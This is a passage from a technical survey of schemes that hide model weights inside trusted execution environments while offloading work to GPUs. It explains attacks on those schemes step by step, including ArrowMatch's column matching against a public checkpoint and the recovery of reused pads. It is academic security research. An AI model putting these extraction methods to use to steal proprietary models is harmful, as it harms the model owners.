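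The unprotected GPU was at least 50 times faster than the enclave, so even the best of these results is well short of the GPU's speed. The timings also exclude the heavy computation of RW, which is done in advance. Tramèr and Boneh recommend the pad for a server that receives data at irregular intervals and can prepare pads in between.

### Why a secret W needs hidden activations

Slalom hides the inputs and detects wrong answers, but it gives W to the GPU undisguised. It therefore does not stop a device owner from copying the model, which is why Zhang and colleagues left it out of their tests of defences against model theft.

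On a customer's device, W is the secret and the owner already knows the input, so the pad may seem unnecessary. SOTER disguises W instead and sends the inputs in the clear.

As with TEESlice's slices, the problem is that a linear layer's true inputs and outputs determine its weights. Suppose an attacker sees two input-output pairs for the example matrix W: (2, 3) gives (8, 11), and (1, 1) gives (3, 5). Subtracting the second pair twice from the first shows that (0, 1) gives (2, 1), which is the second row of W. Subtracting this new pair from the second shows that (1, 0) gives (1, 4), which is the first row.

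In general, with n linearly independent inputs as the rows of a matrix A, and the matching outputs as the rows of B,

AW = B, so W = A⁻¹B.

Each token supplies one row, so a few thousand tokens of text can be enough for n = 4,096. The quality of the disguise does not matter, because the disguised matrix is not in the equation.

In an LLM, the attention step can expose the true outputs. The model multiplies X by one weight matrix to get the queries Q and by another to get the keys K, then multiplies Q by K. If the TEE sends X to the GPU in the clear and later sends Q in the clear for the attention product, the device owner can solve for the weight matrix that links them. A nonlinear function between two visible activations makes the equations harder to solve, but the function is public.

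For this reason, *SLIP* (2024), which splits each weight matrix between a trusted party and the user's device, masks the activations. *ShadowNet* (2020) likewise masks the inputs of its offloaded layers. On a user's device, then, Slalom's pad protects the weights, although it was designed to protect the input.

### A fresh pad for every token

An image classifier runs once per image, while an LLM runs once for every token it generates. Each run needs a new R and a new RW for every layer that uses a pad, so a long answer can use up pads faster than an idle device can make them.

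*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* measures the overhead on LLaMA-3 8B, a model with 32 blocks. The design it examines needs a pad only for the last feed-forward matrix in each block. That matrix takes 112 MB at 16 bits per weight and 224 MB as the 32-bit integers that the pad requires, so it does not fit in a consumer TEE. Computing RW for it took more than 70 milliseconds, or over 2 seconds per token for the whole model. With a prompt of 128 tokens, the user waited 187 seconds for the first token. The test used a single processor thread, so a better program could be faster, but it would still have to repeat all the work that offloading was meant to save.

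Preparing the pads in advance does not help much. At 2 seconds per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens needs more than half an hour of preparation. The model owner could compute RW on its own servers, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but the device would then have to download the results. For this one matrix, RW is 4,096 32-bit numbers per block, or about 0.5 MB per token over 32 blocks. That is roughly 500 MB for 1,000 tokens, and a model meant to work offline would stop when the downloaded results ran out.

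Many systems take a shortcut. The TEE prepares a small stock of, say, ten vectors n₁ to n₁₀ and their products with W. For each token it draws ten random coefficients and mixes the stock:

R = α₁n₁ + … + α₁₀n₁₀, so RW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α₁₀(n₁₀W).

The correction for one block then takes 0.23 milliseconds instead of 70, and the wait for the first token falls from 187 seconds to 3.61 seconds.

The shortcut also makes the pad insecure. A true pad for this layer could be any vector in a 14,336-dimensional space, but the mixtures all lie in the same ten-dimensional subspace. The device owner can find that subspace by submitting a vector of zeros to the masking step a dozen times, since the TEE then returns only the pad. A projection then removes the pad from any later message. In the design under attack, the pad hid a secret reordering of the activations, so removing it let the attacker recover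 the reordering and then the weights. The attack took about six minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B.

The attack assumes that the device owner feeds chosen values into the TEE. Most threat models assume an honest-but-curious owner, who would not do this, but a customer who controls the operating system can. A larger stock of vectors would not help much, because a TEE with 128 MB can hold at most 56 per layer.

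SOTER's integrity check uses a similar stock and has the same weakness. It mixes ten stored test inputs into a challenge, hides the challenge among the real data and compares the GPU's answer with the known one. An attacker who has learned the ten-dimensional space containing the challenges can recognize them, answer them correctly and falsify the rest. Freivalds' check avoids this problem because it sends the GPU no challenges.

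*MirageNet* (2026), a design for image networks, fetches the stored pad corrections while the GPU is computing. This shortens the wait for data from memory, but each use still requires computing a fresh correction.

### Hiding both sides of an attention product

Slalom's pad does not suit attention products, because the TEE cannot precompute two of the cross terms. If the TEE computes attention itself, it becomes the bottleneck. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEE and Crypto-protected Accelerators*, found that attention products took about 55% of the execution time inside the TEE, and softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions, took another 35%.

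Their system, TwinShield, makes the GPU compute the cross terms too. Call the pads S and T. The TEE stacks the rows of Q + S on top of the rows of aS, where a is a secret number, and shuffles them all. It does the same with K + T and bT. The GPU multiplies the two enlarged matrices without knowing which rows are which. The TEE undoes the shuffle, divides out a and b, and has four products, which it combines:

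QKᵀ = (Q + S)(K + T)ᵀ − (Q + S)Tᵀ − S(K + T)ᵀ + STᵀ

With single numbers modulo 97, let Q = 5, K = 7, S = 20 and T = 30. The four products are 25·37 = 52, 25·30 = 71, 20·37 = 61 and 20·30 = 18, and 52 − 71 − 61 + 18 = −62 = 35, which is 5·7. The GPU does four times as much multiplication as the original product needs and returns four times as many numbers, but the TEE only has to scale and add.

The exponential is the most computationally demanding part of softmax. The TEE sends x − r to the GPU, which returns e^(x − r), and the TEE multiplies this by a stored e^r to get e^x. Overall, TwinShield moves about 87% of the computation to the GPU and runs four to six times faster than earlier approaches, including checks on the results.

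These masks are weaker than Slalom's pad. Xue and colleagues base their security estimate on the enormous number of possible shuffles, but an attacker can work on two rows at a time. If one row is q + s and another is a·s, dividing the second by a and subtracting the result from the first leaves q. The entries of q must be small compared with p, or the attention products would wrap around, so a correct guess of the two rows and a is easy to recognize. With 256 rows and an 8-bit a, as in the paper's example, there are fewer than 17 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can try quickly. The softmax mask has the limited range described above, because an exponential grows too fast for r to take large values.

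Wang and colleagues protect attention with their own obfuscation scheme, ArrowCloak. The TEE scales each row of Q, adds a different multiple of one secret vector v to each, and then shuffles the rows. It treats K in the same way with another vector. Because the mask is built from a single vector rather than a full random matrix, the cross terms need only the product of K with one vector, which takes about nl multiplications instead of nl². The TEE can handle this much computation, but the mask has very little randomness for its size. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* exploits this kind of low-rank structure to break ArrowCloak's protection of the weights.

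### The cost of crossing between TEE and GPU

Every offloaded product needs a round trip between the TEE and the GPU. Slalom moves over 50 MB for each image VGG16 classifies. In an LLM block, the GPU has to compute the queries, keys and values, then the two attention products, the output projection and the two feed-forward stages. With everything else in the TEE, this makes about six round trips per block, or nearly 200 per token in a model of 32 blocks. On phones, *TensorShield* (2025) finds that each switch between the TEE and the normal world takes longer as the shared memory grows.

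Long texts greatly increase the amount of data sent between the TEE and the GPU. For a prompt of 6,000 tokens, each attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations in a block) produces 36 million scores, and a Slalom-style design sends them all to the TEE for softmax and then back to the GPU. LLaMA-3 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 blocks, so the scores total about 74 GB at 16 bits each. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, measured a bandwidth of about 15 GB per second between shared memory and the GPU on a server with Intel's newer TDX technology. At that speed, the scores would take about 5 seconds to transfer in each direction. The data also has to be copied one extra time, because the GPU cannot read the TEE's private memory directly.

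VeriAttn leaves softmax on the GPU, and the TEE only checks the results. To check the exponentials, the TEE raises each GPU output to a small secret power, multiplies the results together, and compares the logarithm of the product with the sum of the scores weighted by the same powers. For matrix products, VeriAttn uses a floating-point version of Freivalds' check that accepts small rounding differences. The GPU still sends the scores to the TEE for checking, but the TEE no longer has to send them back, and the transfers overlap with the GPU's work.

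For prompts of 6,000 tokens, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.60 to 3.38 times faster than a Slalom-style split. When generating 10,000 tokens, it was 3.86 to 5.42 times faster per token than the split and 2.21 to 3.15 times faster than running the whole model in the TEE. The split was therefore slower during generation than using the TEE alone for every model tested. When the stored keys and values no longer fit in GPU memory, the split has to transfer them to the GPU for each new token, and the GPU does too little computation on them to make up for the delay.

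VeriAttn checks the GPU's work but doesn't hide weights or activations, so a model owner cannot use it unmodified to protect a model. Adding masks would require the TEE to do much of the work it had avoided. VeriAttn also relies on a server's TEE, which has far more memory than a phone's.

*TensorShield* reduces the overhead by measuring how long each part of a model takes in the TEE and on the GPU, including the time for masking and switching, and placing each part accordingly. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) goes further, needing only two exchanges between the TEE and the GPU per run, regardless of the number of layers. It reports that Slalom is 14 times slower than unprotected inference on ResNet-18, and that designs such as TEESlice, ShadowNet and ArrowCloak need more exchanges with every added layer.

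## ShadowNet, TransLinkGuard and the ArrowMatch attack

Slalom's pad hides the activations and Freivalds' check catches false results, but the GPU still has to hold the weight matrices in some form. Most weight obfuscation schemes published between 2020 and 2025 disguise a matrix by reordering its columns, rescaling them, or both. The TEE can undo these changes with little computation, but researchers showed in 2025 that an attacker with the public checkpoint can undo them too.

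### How much work the correction may take

Disguising the weights and correcting the result must together take far less computation than XW, or offloading gains nothing. Wang and colleagues express this as a rule about how the computation grows.

For a matrix of width n and a text of l tokens, the product takes O(n²l) operations. The correction should take only O(nl), a small, fixed number of operations per output value. Even for BERT-Base, a small language model with n = 768, the difference is a factor of several hundred, and it grows with n.

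### Reordering and rescaling

Reordering the columns of W and scaling them both satisfy the rule, because each column produces its own output. If the columns are w₁ to wₙ, the first number in a token's output is X·w₁, the second is X·w₂, and so on. Moving a column therefore moves its output, and multiplying a column by 2 doubles its output.

In matrix form, a diagonal matrix D holds one secret multiplier for each column, and a permutation matrix Π puts the columns in a secret order. The disguise and the recovery are

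W_obf = WDΠ

XW = (X·W_obf)Π⁻¹D⁻¹

The TEE never has to build these matrices. It moves each output number back to its place and divides it by one multiplier.

Take a private matrix with the columns (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). The model owner multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 0.5, then swaps them, so the GPU receives (0.05, 0.5) and (2, 0.2). For the input X = (2, 3), the GPU computes

2·0.05 + 3·0.5 = 1.6 and 2·2 + 3·0.2 = 4.6.

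The TEE swaps these to get (4.6, 1.6), then divides them by 2 and 0.5 respectively to get (2.3, 3.2). Multiplying X by the private matrix gives the same result.

Seven published schemes rely on these two operations, with some additions:

| Scheme | Venue | What the GPU receives | Secret keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTER | USENIX ATC 2022 | μW | One multiplier μ, changed periodically |
| ShadowNet | IEEE S&P 2023 | (WD + F′)Π, with extra random columns | D, Π and the choice of mask for each column |
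| TransLinkGuard | ACM Multimedia 2024 | πᵀW for most matrices, Wπ for the attention output | One order π per block |
| Tempo | IJCNN 2024 | c·W·Π | Multipliers c and order Π |
| KV-Shield | MobiArch 2024 | WΠ | Π |
| CoreGuard | Preprint, 2024 | WΠ | One Π shared by all layers |
| TSQP | IEEE S&P 2025 | W_dissim / s | Scale s and the difference between W and W_dissim |

### ShadowNet: masks that the GPU multiplies too

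*ShadowNet* adds a mask to each column and still keeps the TEE's work small. It does so by sending the masks to the GPU as well, hidden among the other columns. The scheme was built for image networks, whose convolution filters play the same role as the columns of a matrix. For a layer with 64 columns, the preparation runs as follows:

1. The model owner generates 12 random columns, f₁ to f₁₂.
2. The owner multiplies each private column wᵢ by a secret number λᵢ and adds one of the random columns. Several private columns share each mask.
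3. The owner puts the 64 masked columns and the 12 random ones together and shuffles all 76.

The GPU multiplies the input by all 76 columns. If column i was masked with f, the TEE finds the outputs for the masked column and for f, subtracts one from the other, and divides by λᵢ:

X·wᵢ = (X·(λᵢwᵢ + f) − X·f) / λᵢ

This takes one subtraction and one division for each output number. In the two-column example with mask f = (3, 1), the masked columns are (5, 1.2) and (3.05, 1.5). For X = (2, 3), the three outputs are 13.6, 10.6 and 9. The TEE computes (13.6 − 9)/2 = 2.3 and (10.6 − 9)/0.5 = 3.2, as before.

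The number of extra columns is adjustable. Adding 20% more makes the GPU do about 20% more multiplication and increases AlexNet's convolution weights from 242 to 291 MB. ShadowNet also hides the activations with Slalom's pad, which slowed inference considerably on a phone-class board. MobileNets, a compact image network, took 284 milliseconds longer per image than without protection, and about 200 of those were spent loading fresh pads. Across four networks, the time per image rose by between 61% and 221%. Using the board's GPU instead of its main processor saved at most 13%, and it made the protected ResNet-44 slower because the frequent switching between the TEE and the GPU took more time than the GPU saved.

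The paper supports its security claim with a theorem. Many different private matrices could have produced the same 76 shuffled columns, and the theorem states that an attacker has no reason to consider one of them more likely than another. This holds only if the attacker knows nothing about the private matrix beforehand, but someone with the public checkpoint from which the model was fine-tuned knows a great deal about it.

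### TransLinkGuard: reordering a whole transformer block

ShadowNet returns to the TEE after every linear layer. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses a reordering for transformers that needs the TEE only twice in each block.

The model owner draws a secret order πᵢ for block i and applies it to the rows of the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. Each row multiplies one number of the input, so the result is correct only if the input arrives in the same order:

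(xπᵢ)(πᵢᵀW_q) = xW_q

The owner also reorders the columns of the attention output matrix and the constants used in normalization, so that the result leaves the attention step in order πᵢ. The GPU can then compute all of attention, including softmax, without help. The feed-forward part prepares the activation for the next block, which uses a different order πᵢ₊₁:

1. The GPU multiplies the activation by the first feed-forward matrix, whose rows are also in order πᵢ, and applies the nonlinear function. The result, a, is in its original order.
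2. The TEE adds a one-time pad m to a and rearranges the sum into order πᵢ₊₁.
3. The GPU multiplies this by the second feed-forward matrix W_b, whose rows are in the same order, and returns aW_b + mW_b.
4. The TEE subtracts mW_b, which it has stored beforehand. It then adds the activation carried over from the attention step, normalizes the sum and sends it on in order πᵢ₊₁.

In step 2, the pad and the reordering each hide the other. The GPU has already seen a, so if the TEE sent it back reordered but without the pad, an attacker could compare the two lists and work out the new order. If the TEE sent back a + m in the original order, the attacker could subtract a and learn the pad m.

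Li and colleagues calculated that the TEE performs 0.0115% of LLaMA2-7B's arithmetic operations for a text of 128 tokens. They did not measure running time, and their count leaves out mW_b, the product that took more than two seconds per token in the tests of LLaMA-3 8B with a TransLinkGuard-like design.

Their security argument is that nobody can guess the order. A width of d allows d! orders, and for d = 4,096 that number has about 13,000 digits. But an attacker who can check individual rows or columns against a reference can place them one by one instead of guessing the whole order at once. Checking each of 4,096 disguised columns against each of 4,096 reference columns takes about 17 million comparisons. The formulas also leave the first block's attention matrices in their original order, because the model's input arrives in that order.

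### TSQP: training the model away from its public relative

TSQP, a scheme for compressed models, comes closest to accounting for an attacker who has a public checkpoint. A compressed model stores each weight as a small integer, and multiplying the integers by a scale s restores the approximate weights. TSQP gives the integers to the GPU and keeps s in the TEE, which multiplies the GPU's outputs by s. This step alone hides the weights in the same way as SOTER, with a single multiplier for a whole matrix.

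Under TSQP, the model owner also adds a training penalty for weights that resemble those of the public checkpoint, on top of the usual penalty for wrong answers. Two settings, α and β, control how strongly this pushes the private weights away from the public ones. High values damage the model because a fine-tuned model depends on what the public model has already learned. When Wang and colleagues tested TSQP, they had to search for values that met the accuracy requirement.

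### ArrowMatch: recognizing columns by their direction

Wang and colleagues presented ArrowMatch at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. The attack relies on the directions of a weight matrix's columns, which fine-tuning barely changes and which reordering and rescaling the columns do not change at all.

They measured the first fact with cosine distance, which depends only on direction:

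distance(u, v) = 1 − (u·v) / (|u||v|)

It is 0 for columns that point the same way and 1 for columns at right angles. For three models fine-tuned on four datasets, they compared each private column with columns of the public checkpoint:

| Public column compared with the private one | Cosine distance | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| The column from which it was fine-tuned | 0.0006 | about 2° |
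| The next closest column | 0.7999 | about 78° |
| A random other column | 0.9951 | almost 90° |

Fine-tuning had rotated the columns by about two degrees, while the nearest wrong candidate was almost 90 degrees away. Wang and colleagues attribute the small change to the need to preserve the public model's abilities, and cite research showing that fine-tuning changes can be written as low-rank matrices. The second reason is weaker, because a low-rank change can still be large. The measurements are better evidence than either explanation.

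The second fact follows from the rule that the TEE's corrections must take little computation. Suppose the TEE may only multiply each output by a constant c. To recover the real column w's output from that of the disguised column ŵ, it needs c(X·ŵ) = X·w for every input X. This requires w = cŵ, so the two columns must lie along the same line. If c is negative, they point in opposite directions, but the attacker can allow for that by ignoring the sign of the cosine.

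The attack has two steps.

1. **Recover the order.** For every disguised column, the attacker computes the cosine distance to every column of the same layer in the public checkpoint. The closest one shows where the disguised column belongs.
2. **Recover the lengths.** The attacker multiplies each disguised column by the length of its public partner divided by its own length. This gives a good estimate, because fine-tuning changes lengths only slightly. The attacker then trains the assembled model briefly on less than 1% as much data as the original training set.

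In the two-column example, let the public columns be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The attacker sees (0.05, 0.5) and (2, 0.2) on the GPU:

| Disguised column | Distance to (1, 0) | Distance to (0, 1) | Recovered position |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.5) | 0.900 | 0.005 | Second |
| (2, 0.2) | 0.005 | 0.900 | First |

Both public columns have length 1. The disguised column (2, 0.2) has length 2.01, so the attacker divides it by 2.01 and gets (0.995, 0.0995). This estimate is half a percent shorter than the private column, (1, 0.1), but has exactly the same direction. The attacker takes only the column's position and approximate length from the public model. Its direction, which includes the changes made by the private training, comes from the disguised column.

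ShadowNet's masks require the attacker to do one more search. The TEE recovers a column by subtracting one output from another, so the attacker can subtract the columns in the same way. The 76 shuffled columns form 5,700 ordered pairs, and the attacker can compare each pair's difference with the 64 public columns. In the example, (5, 1.2) − (3, 1) = (2, 0.2), which again points almost exactly along (1, 0). For most of TransLinkGuard's matrices, the attacker compares rows instead of columns, since the scheme moves whole rows. Alternatively, the attacker can recover πᵢ from the columns of the attention output matrix, and the same permutation applies to the other attention matrices in the block.

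The matching needs no queries or recorded activations, so neither Slalom's pad nor query limits can stop it. Refreshing the keys does not help either, because a new multiplier or a new column order leaves each column's direction unchanged, so the attacker can match the new version as easily as the old one.

### Results on five schemes

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, Tempo and ShadowNet. They left out KV-Shield and CoreGuard, which in their view use the same obfuscation as TransLinkGuard. They used the same four victim models, with up to 1.5 billion weights, and the same seven datasets as when they measured the white-box and black-box levels.

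The first step recovered over 99% of the column order. It made no measurable errors for the text models reported, BERT-Base and GPT2-Base, and misplaced at most 0.02% of the columns for ViT-Base. After the second step, column lengths matched the victim's to more than 98%.

The table compares ArrowMatch with a naive attack, in which the attacker copies the disguised weights unchanged into a surrogate model and trains it. The averages cover all models and datasets and are given as multiples of the black-box level.

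| Protection | Naive attack, average | ArrowMatch, average | ArrowMatch, ViT-Base on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTER | 0.62 | 1.68 | 87.77% |
| TSQP | 0.62 | 1.64 | 86.77% |
| TransLinkGuard | 0.68 | 1.68 | 89.89% |
| Tempo | 0.62 | 1.68 | 89.86% |
| ShadowNet | 0.65 | 1.67 | 89.50% |

Across the five schemes, ArrowMatch surrogates averaged 1.67 times the black-box accuracy, close to the 1.70 for fully exposed weights. On CIFAR-100, white-box accuracy for ViT-Base is about 49 percentage points above black-box accuracy. Every ViT-Base surrogate came within 6 points of the white-box figure, so each scheme lost most of the protection that a TEE is meant to provide. For GPT2-XL, the largest model, the surrogates for TransLinkGuard, Tempo and ShadowNet all matched the white-box accuracy of 94.95% on film reviews.

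TSQP resisted the attack slightly better than the other schemes. Its best result was with GPT2-Base on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The surrogate reached 73.29% accuracy, compared with about 80% or more for the other schemes and 81.15% for exposed weights. The black-box level was 42.64%, so the attacker still recovered most of the gap between black-box access and exposed weights. The layers that SOTER keeps in the TEE made almost no difference to its average surrogate accuracy.

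The attack also worked on models fine-tuned with LoRA. With rank-16 adapters, surrogates averaged 1.66 to 1.70 times the black-box level, depending on the scheme, compared with 1.75 times for exposed weights.

All these victim models were fine-tuned for a single classification task. A company that trains a public model for much longer, on far more data, could rotate its columns further, but hiding them would take a large rotation because the gap between 2 and 78 degrees is wide. The TSQP results suggest that deliberately moving the weights away from the public model's reduces accuracy long before it closes that gap.

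### Why the schemes' own tests looked good

Many schemes passed their own security tests because the naive attack is weak. Shuffled and stretched weights are a worse starting point for training than no private weights at all. The attack's surrogates averaged 0.64 times the black-box level, and many did no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, where a guess is right 1% of the time, the naive surrogate of a ShadowNet-protected ViT-Base reached 1.22% accuracy.

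The figure of 0.64 is below the black-box level, which should have been a warning, because it means that the simulated attacker used the disguised weights badly. An attacker can always ignore those weights and carry out the ordinary black-box attack, so no defence can push a competent attacker far below that level.

*ShadowNet* reports a test of this kind. The simulated attacker copied the transformed weights into a new network, froze them, and trained extra layers to undo the transformation. The network learned more slowly than one with frozen random weights. The paper concluded from this that the transformed weights contained no useful information about the originals. But the test measured how hard it is to find the inverse transformation by training, and the attacker had no public checkpoint to compare with the transformed weights.

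Li and colleagues tested TransLinkGuard on five models, including LLaMA2-7B, and found that surrogates averaged 1.01 times the black-box level, compared with 2.50 times for exposed weights. They also considered an attacker who understands the scheme. To replace the TEE's step, this attacker retrained the second feed-forward matrix and the normalization, about a third of the weights, and kept the rest of the locked model fixed. On grade-school mathematics problems, this attacker's LLaMA2-7B surrogate reached 5.29%, compared with 1.04% for the black-box attack and 42.68% for exposed weights.

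In the same experiments, the attacker on ShadowNet had a better method, taken from *No Privacy Left Outside*, and started the surrogate from decoded weights. This surrogate averaged 2.23 times the black-box level. For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, it answered 81.63% of reading-comprehension questions correctly, almost the same as with exposed weights (81.66%), while the TransLinkGuard surrogate answered 4.24% correctly. The comparison was therefore uneven, because nobody had tried to decode TransLinkGuard's weights. The later ArrowMatch attack brought the two schemes to almost the same level.

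### Matching all the columns at once

*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes a similar attack called Model Stealing attack with Prior. The prior is again the public checkpoint. The attack uses a different method for each kind of disguise.

For reordered weights, it builds a table of similarities between the disguised and the public weights, then applies the Hungarian algorithm. This is a standard method for pairing two lists one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. ArrowMatch instead picks the closest partner for each column separately, so two columns can end up with the same partner. Suppose disguised columns A and B have these similarities to public columns 1 and 2:

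| | Public column 1 | Public column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Matching each column separately pairs both A and B with column 1. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs A with 2 and B with 1, because their total of 1.5 is higher than the 1.1 from pairing A with 1 and B with 2. With gaps as wide as those Wang and colleagues measured, both methods give nearly the same answer. Matching all the columns together should matter more when fine-tuning, or a defence such as TSQP, makes the correct match harder to identify.

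For rescaled weights, the attacker compares the variance of the disguised weights with that of the public ones. Multiplying a matrix by μ multiplies its variance by μ², so if the disguised weights have nine times the variance, the multiplier was probably about 3 or −3. For additive masks, the attacker looks for values that do not fit the expected pattern and retrains only those. In each case, the attacker finishes by training on a small dataset.

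Xiong and colleagues report surrogates that reach at least 3.37 times the black-box level for the existing schemes they tested. The multiple depends heavily on how low the black-box level is for the chosen tasks, so it does not show that their attack is twice as strong as ArrowMatch. On the tasks Wang and colleagues used, even fully exposed weights would not have given a multiple of 3.37. Xiong and colleagues also propose a defence, LoRO, which covers the weights with a low-rank mask.

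### GroupCover: mixing columns at a higher price

A disguise can change the direction of the columns if the TEE combines several outputs to recover each number. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *GroupCover*, a year before ArrowMatch. They had found that an attacker could recover about 97% of a secret model protected by existing obfuscation schemes, and they blamed a lack of randomness in the disguises.

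GroupCover sorts the columns of a matrix into k groups. Within each group, it replaces the columns with secret mixtures of one another, then shuffles the result. Take the two private columns from the example and mix them by adding and subtracting:

(1, 0.1) + (0.1, 1) = (1.1, 1.1)

(1, 0.1) − (0.1, 1) = (0.9, −0.9)

Both mixtures lie at 45 degrees to the public columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an attacker can no longer match them to those columns by comparing directions. For X = (2, 3), the GPU returns 5.5 and −0.9. Half their sum is 2.3 and half their difference is 3.2, which are the correct outputs.

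The TEE can easily undo this when only two columns are mixed. In a group of n/k columns, each output is a combination of n/k numbers, so the TEE's work is O(n²l/k). For a matrix of width 4,096 split into eight groups, the TEE needs 512 multiplications per output, compared with one for rescaling and 4,096 for computing the product directly. Using more groups reduces the TEE's work but makes the mixtures smaller and therefore easier to search. ShadowNet combines only two outputs at a time, so its correction needs close to the least computation in this range.

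Zhang and colleagues measured GroupCover's overhead at 19% compared with a scheme that leaves the model unprotected, and found its security close to that of a fully hidden model. Wang and colleagues left GroupCover out of their tests because they consider that it requires too much computation, given that k is a small constant. ArrowMatch's results therefore do not apply to it. The 19% figure may not hold for LLMs, since the work in the TEE grows with the square of the width. Wang and colleagues' own defence, ArrowCloak, tries to change the columns' directions with O(nl) work by adding multiples of one secret vector.

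### Models with no public checkpoint

ArrowMatch needs a public checkpoint to compare the columns with, so its main assumption is that the protected model was fine-tuned from one. Huang and colleagues warn that many attacks on phone AI depend on strong assumptions about how a model is deployed. This one is reasonable for a bank's classifier, because training from scratch is expensive, but not for models from developers that can afford to train their own. Those developers' weights are also the most expensive to lose.

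The attacker needs a reference model closely related to the victim, but it does not have to be public. It could be a leaked older version, or an open version that the developer released before further private training. A public model that only shares the victim's architecture is not enough. Its columns started from different random values, so there is no reason to expect column 17 in one model to resemble column 17 in the other. A developer relying on secrecy would have to keep every closely related model secret for as long as the victim is worth stealing.

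Without a reference, reordering and rescaling are harder to undo, though other leaks can expose the order. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* describes an attack on a TransLinkGuard-like design that reuses pads. Each layer has two secret orders. The attacker knows the order of the first layer's input and uses it to recover the other order in that layer, then the order of the layer's output. The attacker starts the next layer from that output order and can work through the whole model this way. Truly fresh pads would prevent this attack.

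TransLinkGuard's formulas suggest another possible leak, even with fresh pads. The GPU holds the activation in order πᵢ before the TEE's last step and in order πᵢ₊₁ after it. The block adds its result to its input, so the later activation includes the earlier one, and a value that is unusually high for some token before this step will tend to be high afterwards too. An attacker who records both activations for many tokens could probably match their positions by correlation and learn how one order maps to the next. Since the first block uses the original order, the attacker could then continue from block to block without a checkpoint.

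The evidence rules out ArrowMatch, as published, as an attack on a model trained from scratch, but it does not establish that the low-overhead schemes are safe for such a model. The schemes' own tests used attackers who made poor use of the disguised weights, and the later attacks do not settle the question because they, like ArrowMatch, rely on public weights. The attack in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* removes ArrowCloak's mask and then matches columns with the public checkpoint, and the attack by Zhou and colleagues uses public weights to restore the columns' order and scale.

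## ArrowCloak and the ArrowRevelio attack

ArrowMatch succeeds because reordering and rescaling leave each column of a weight matrix on the same line as before. Wang and colleagues, who devised the attack, proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, in the same paper. It gives every column a new direction while keeping the TEE's correction at O(nl). They argued that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard as a well-known problem in cryptography. A year later, in August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* disputed that argument and presented ArrowRevelio, an attack that took under 12 seconds to recover the weights of a small language model protected by ArrowCloak.

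### One secret vector added to every column

The TEE has enough compute to multiply the input by a single vector, in addition to reordering the output numbers and dividing them by constants. ArrowCloak uses this multiplication to change the columns' directions.

To disguise a private matrix with columns w₁ to wₙ, the model owner takes three steps:

1. The owner draws secret numbers k₁ to kₙ and mixes the private columns into one vector, v = k₁w₁ + … + kₙwₙ.
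2. The owner multiplies each column by a secret number pᵢ and adds a secret multiple of v. The new column is pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv.
3. The owner shuffles the columns.

In matrix form, D holds the multipliers pᵢ, the row q holds the multiples qᵢ, and Π is the secret order. Since v is a column and q is a row, vq is a full n × n matrix. The disguise and the recovery are

W_obf = (WD + vq)Π

XW = (X·W_obf·Π⁻¹ − (Xv)q)D⁻¹

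The mask vq has as many entries as W, but each of its columns is a multiple of v, so the TEE doesn't have to multiply X by the whole mask. It computes Xv once, which gives one number per token, and multiplies that number by each qᵢ to get the amount to subtract from each output.

The two-column example from the attack on reordering and rescaling shows how this works if each column gets a third entry. The private columns become (1, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 1, 0). Let v be (1, 0, 1), which is the sum of the first column and a third column, (0, −0.1, 1), that the example otherwise leaves out. With multipliers 2 and 0.5 as before, and multiples of v of 4 and 7, the disguised columns are

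2·(1, 0.1, 0) + 4·(1, 0, 1) = (6, 0.2, 4)

0.5·(0.1, 1, 0) + 7·(1, 0, 1) = (7.05, 0.5, 7)

For the input X = (2, 3, 1), the GPU returns 16.6 and 22.6. If the owner has swapped the columns, the TEE puts these outputs back in order. The TEE then computes Xv = 2 + 1 = 3 and subtracts 4·3 from the first output and 7·3 from the second, which leaves 4.6 and 1.6. It divides these by 2 and 0.5 to get the correct outputs, 2.3 and 3.2.

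For one token and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the TEE needs 4,096 multiplications to compute Xv, 4,096 more to multiply it by the qᵢ, and 4,096 divisions. That is 12,288 operations, compared with 16,777,216 multiplications for the full product. The keys for the matrix are only four lists of 4,096 numbers, which the TEE stores and the model owner replaces periodically.

### Results against ArrowMatch

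ArrowCloak changed the columns' directions. Wang and colleagues measured the cosine distance between each public column and the disguised version of its private counterpart. This distance was close to 0.001 or below under the earlier schemes and about 0.90 under ArrowCloak, compared with almost exactly 1 for randomly chosen pairs of columns.

Without that similarity, ArrowMatch lost most of its advantage over a black-box attack. The table compares the surrogate's accuracy under ArrowCloak with its accuracy under the earlier low-overhead scheme that best resisted the attack on the same task.

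| Victim model and task | ArrowCloak | Best earlier scheme | Black-box level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-10 | 68.53% | 98.01% | 51.92% |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 55.23% | 86.77% | 44.08% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 73.51% | 90.37% | 55.28% |
| GPT2-Base, SST-2 | 52.87% | 89.45% | 48.85% |
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 60.21% | 94.72% | 66.97% |
| All 12 cases, average multiple of black-box level | 1.10 | 1.65 | 1.00 |

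Wang and colleagues describe this as a 6.5-fold improvement. That figure is the ratio between the excesses over the black-box level, which were 0.65 for the best earlier schemes and 0.10 for ArrowCloak. The surrogates' average accuracy itself fell by about a third, from 87.18% to 60.00%.

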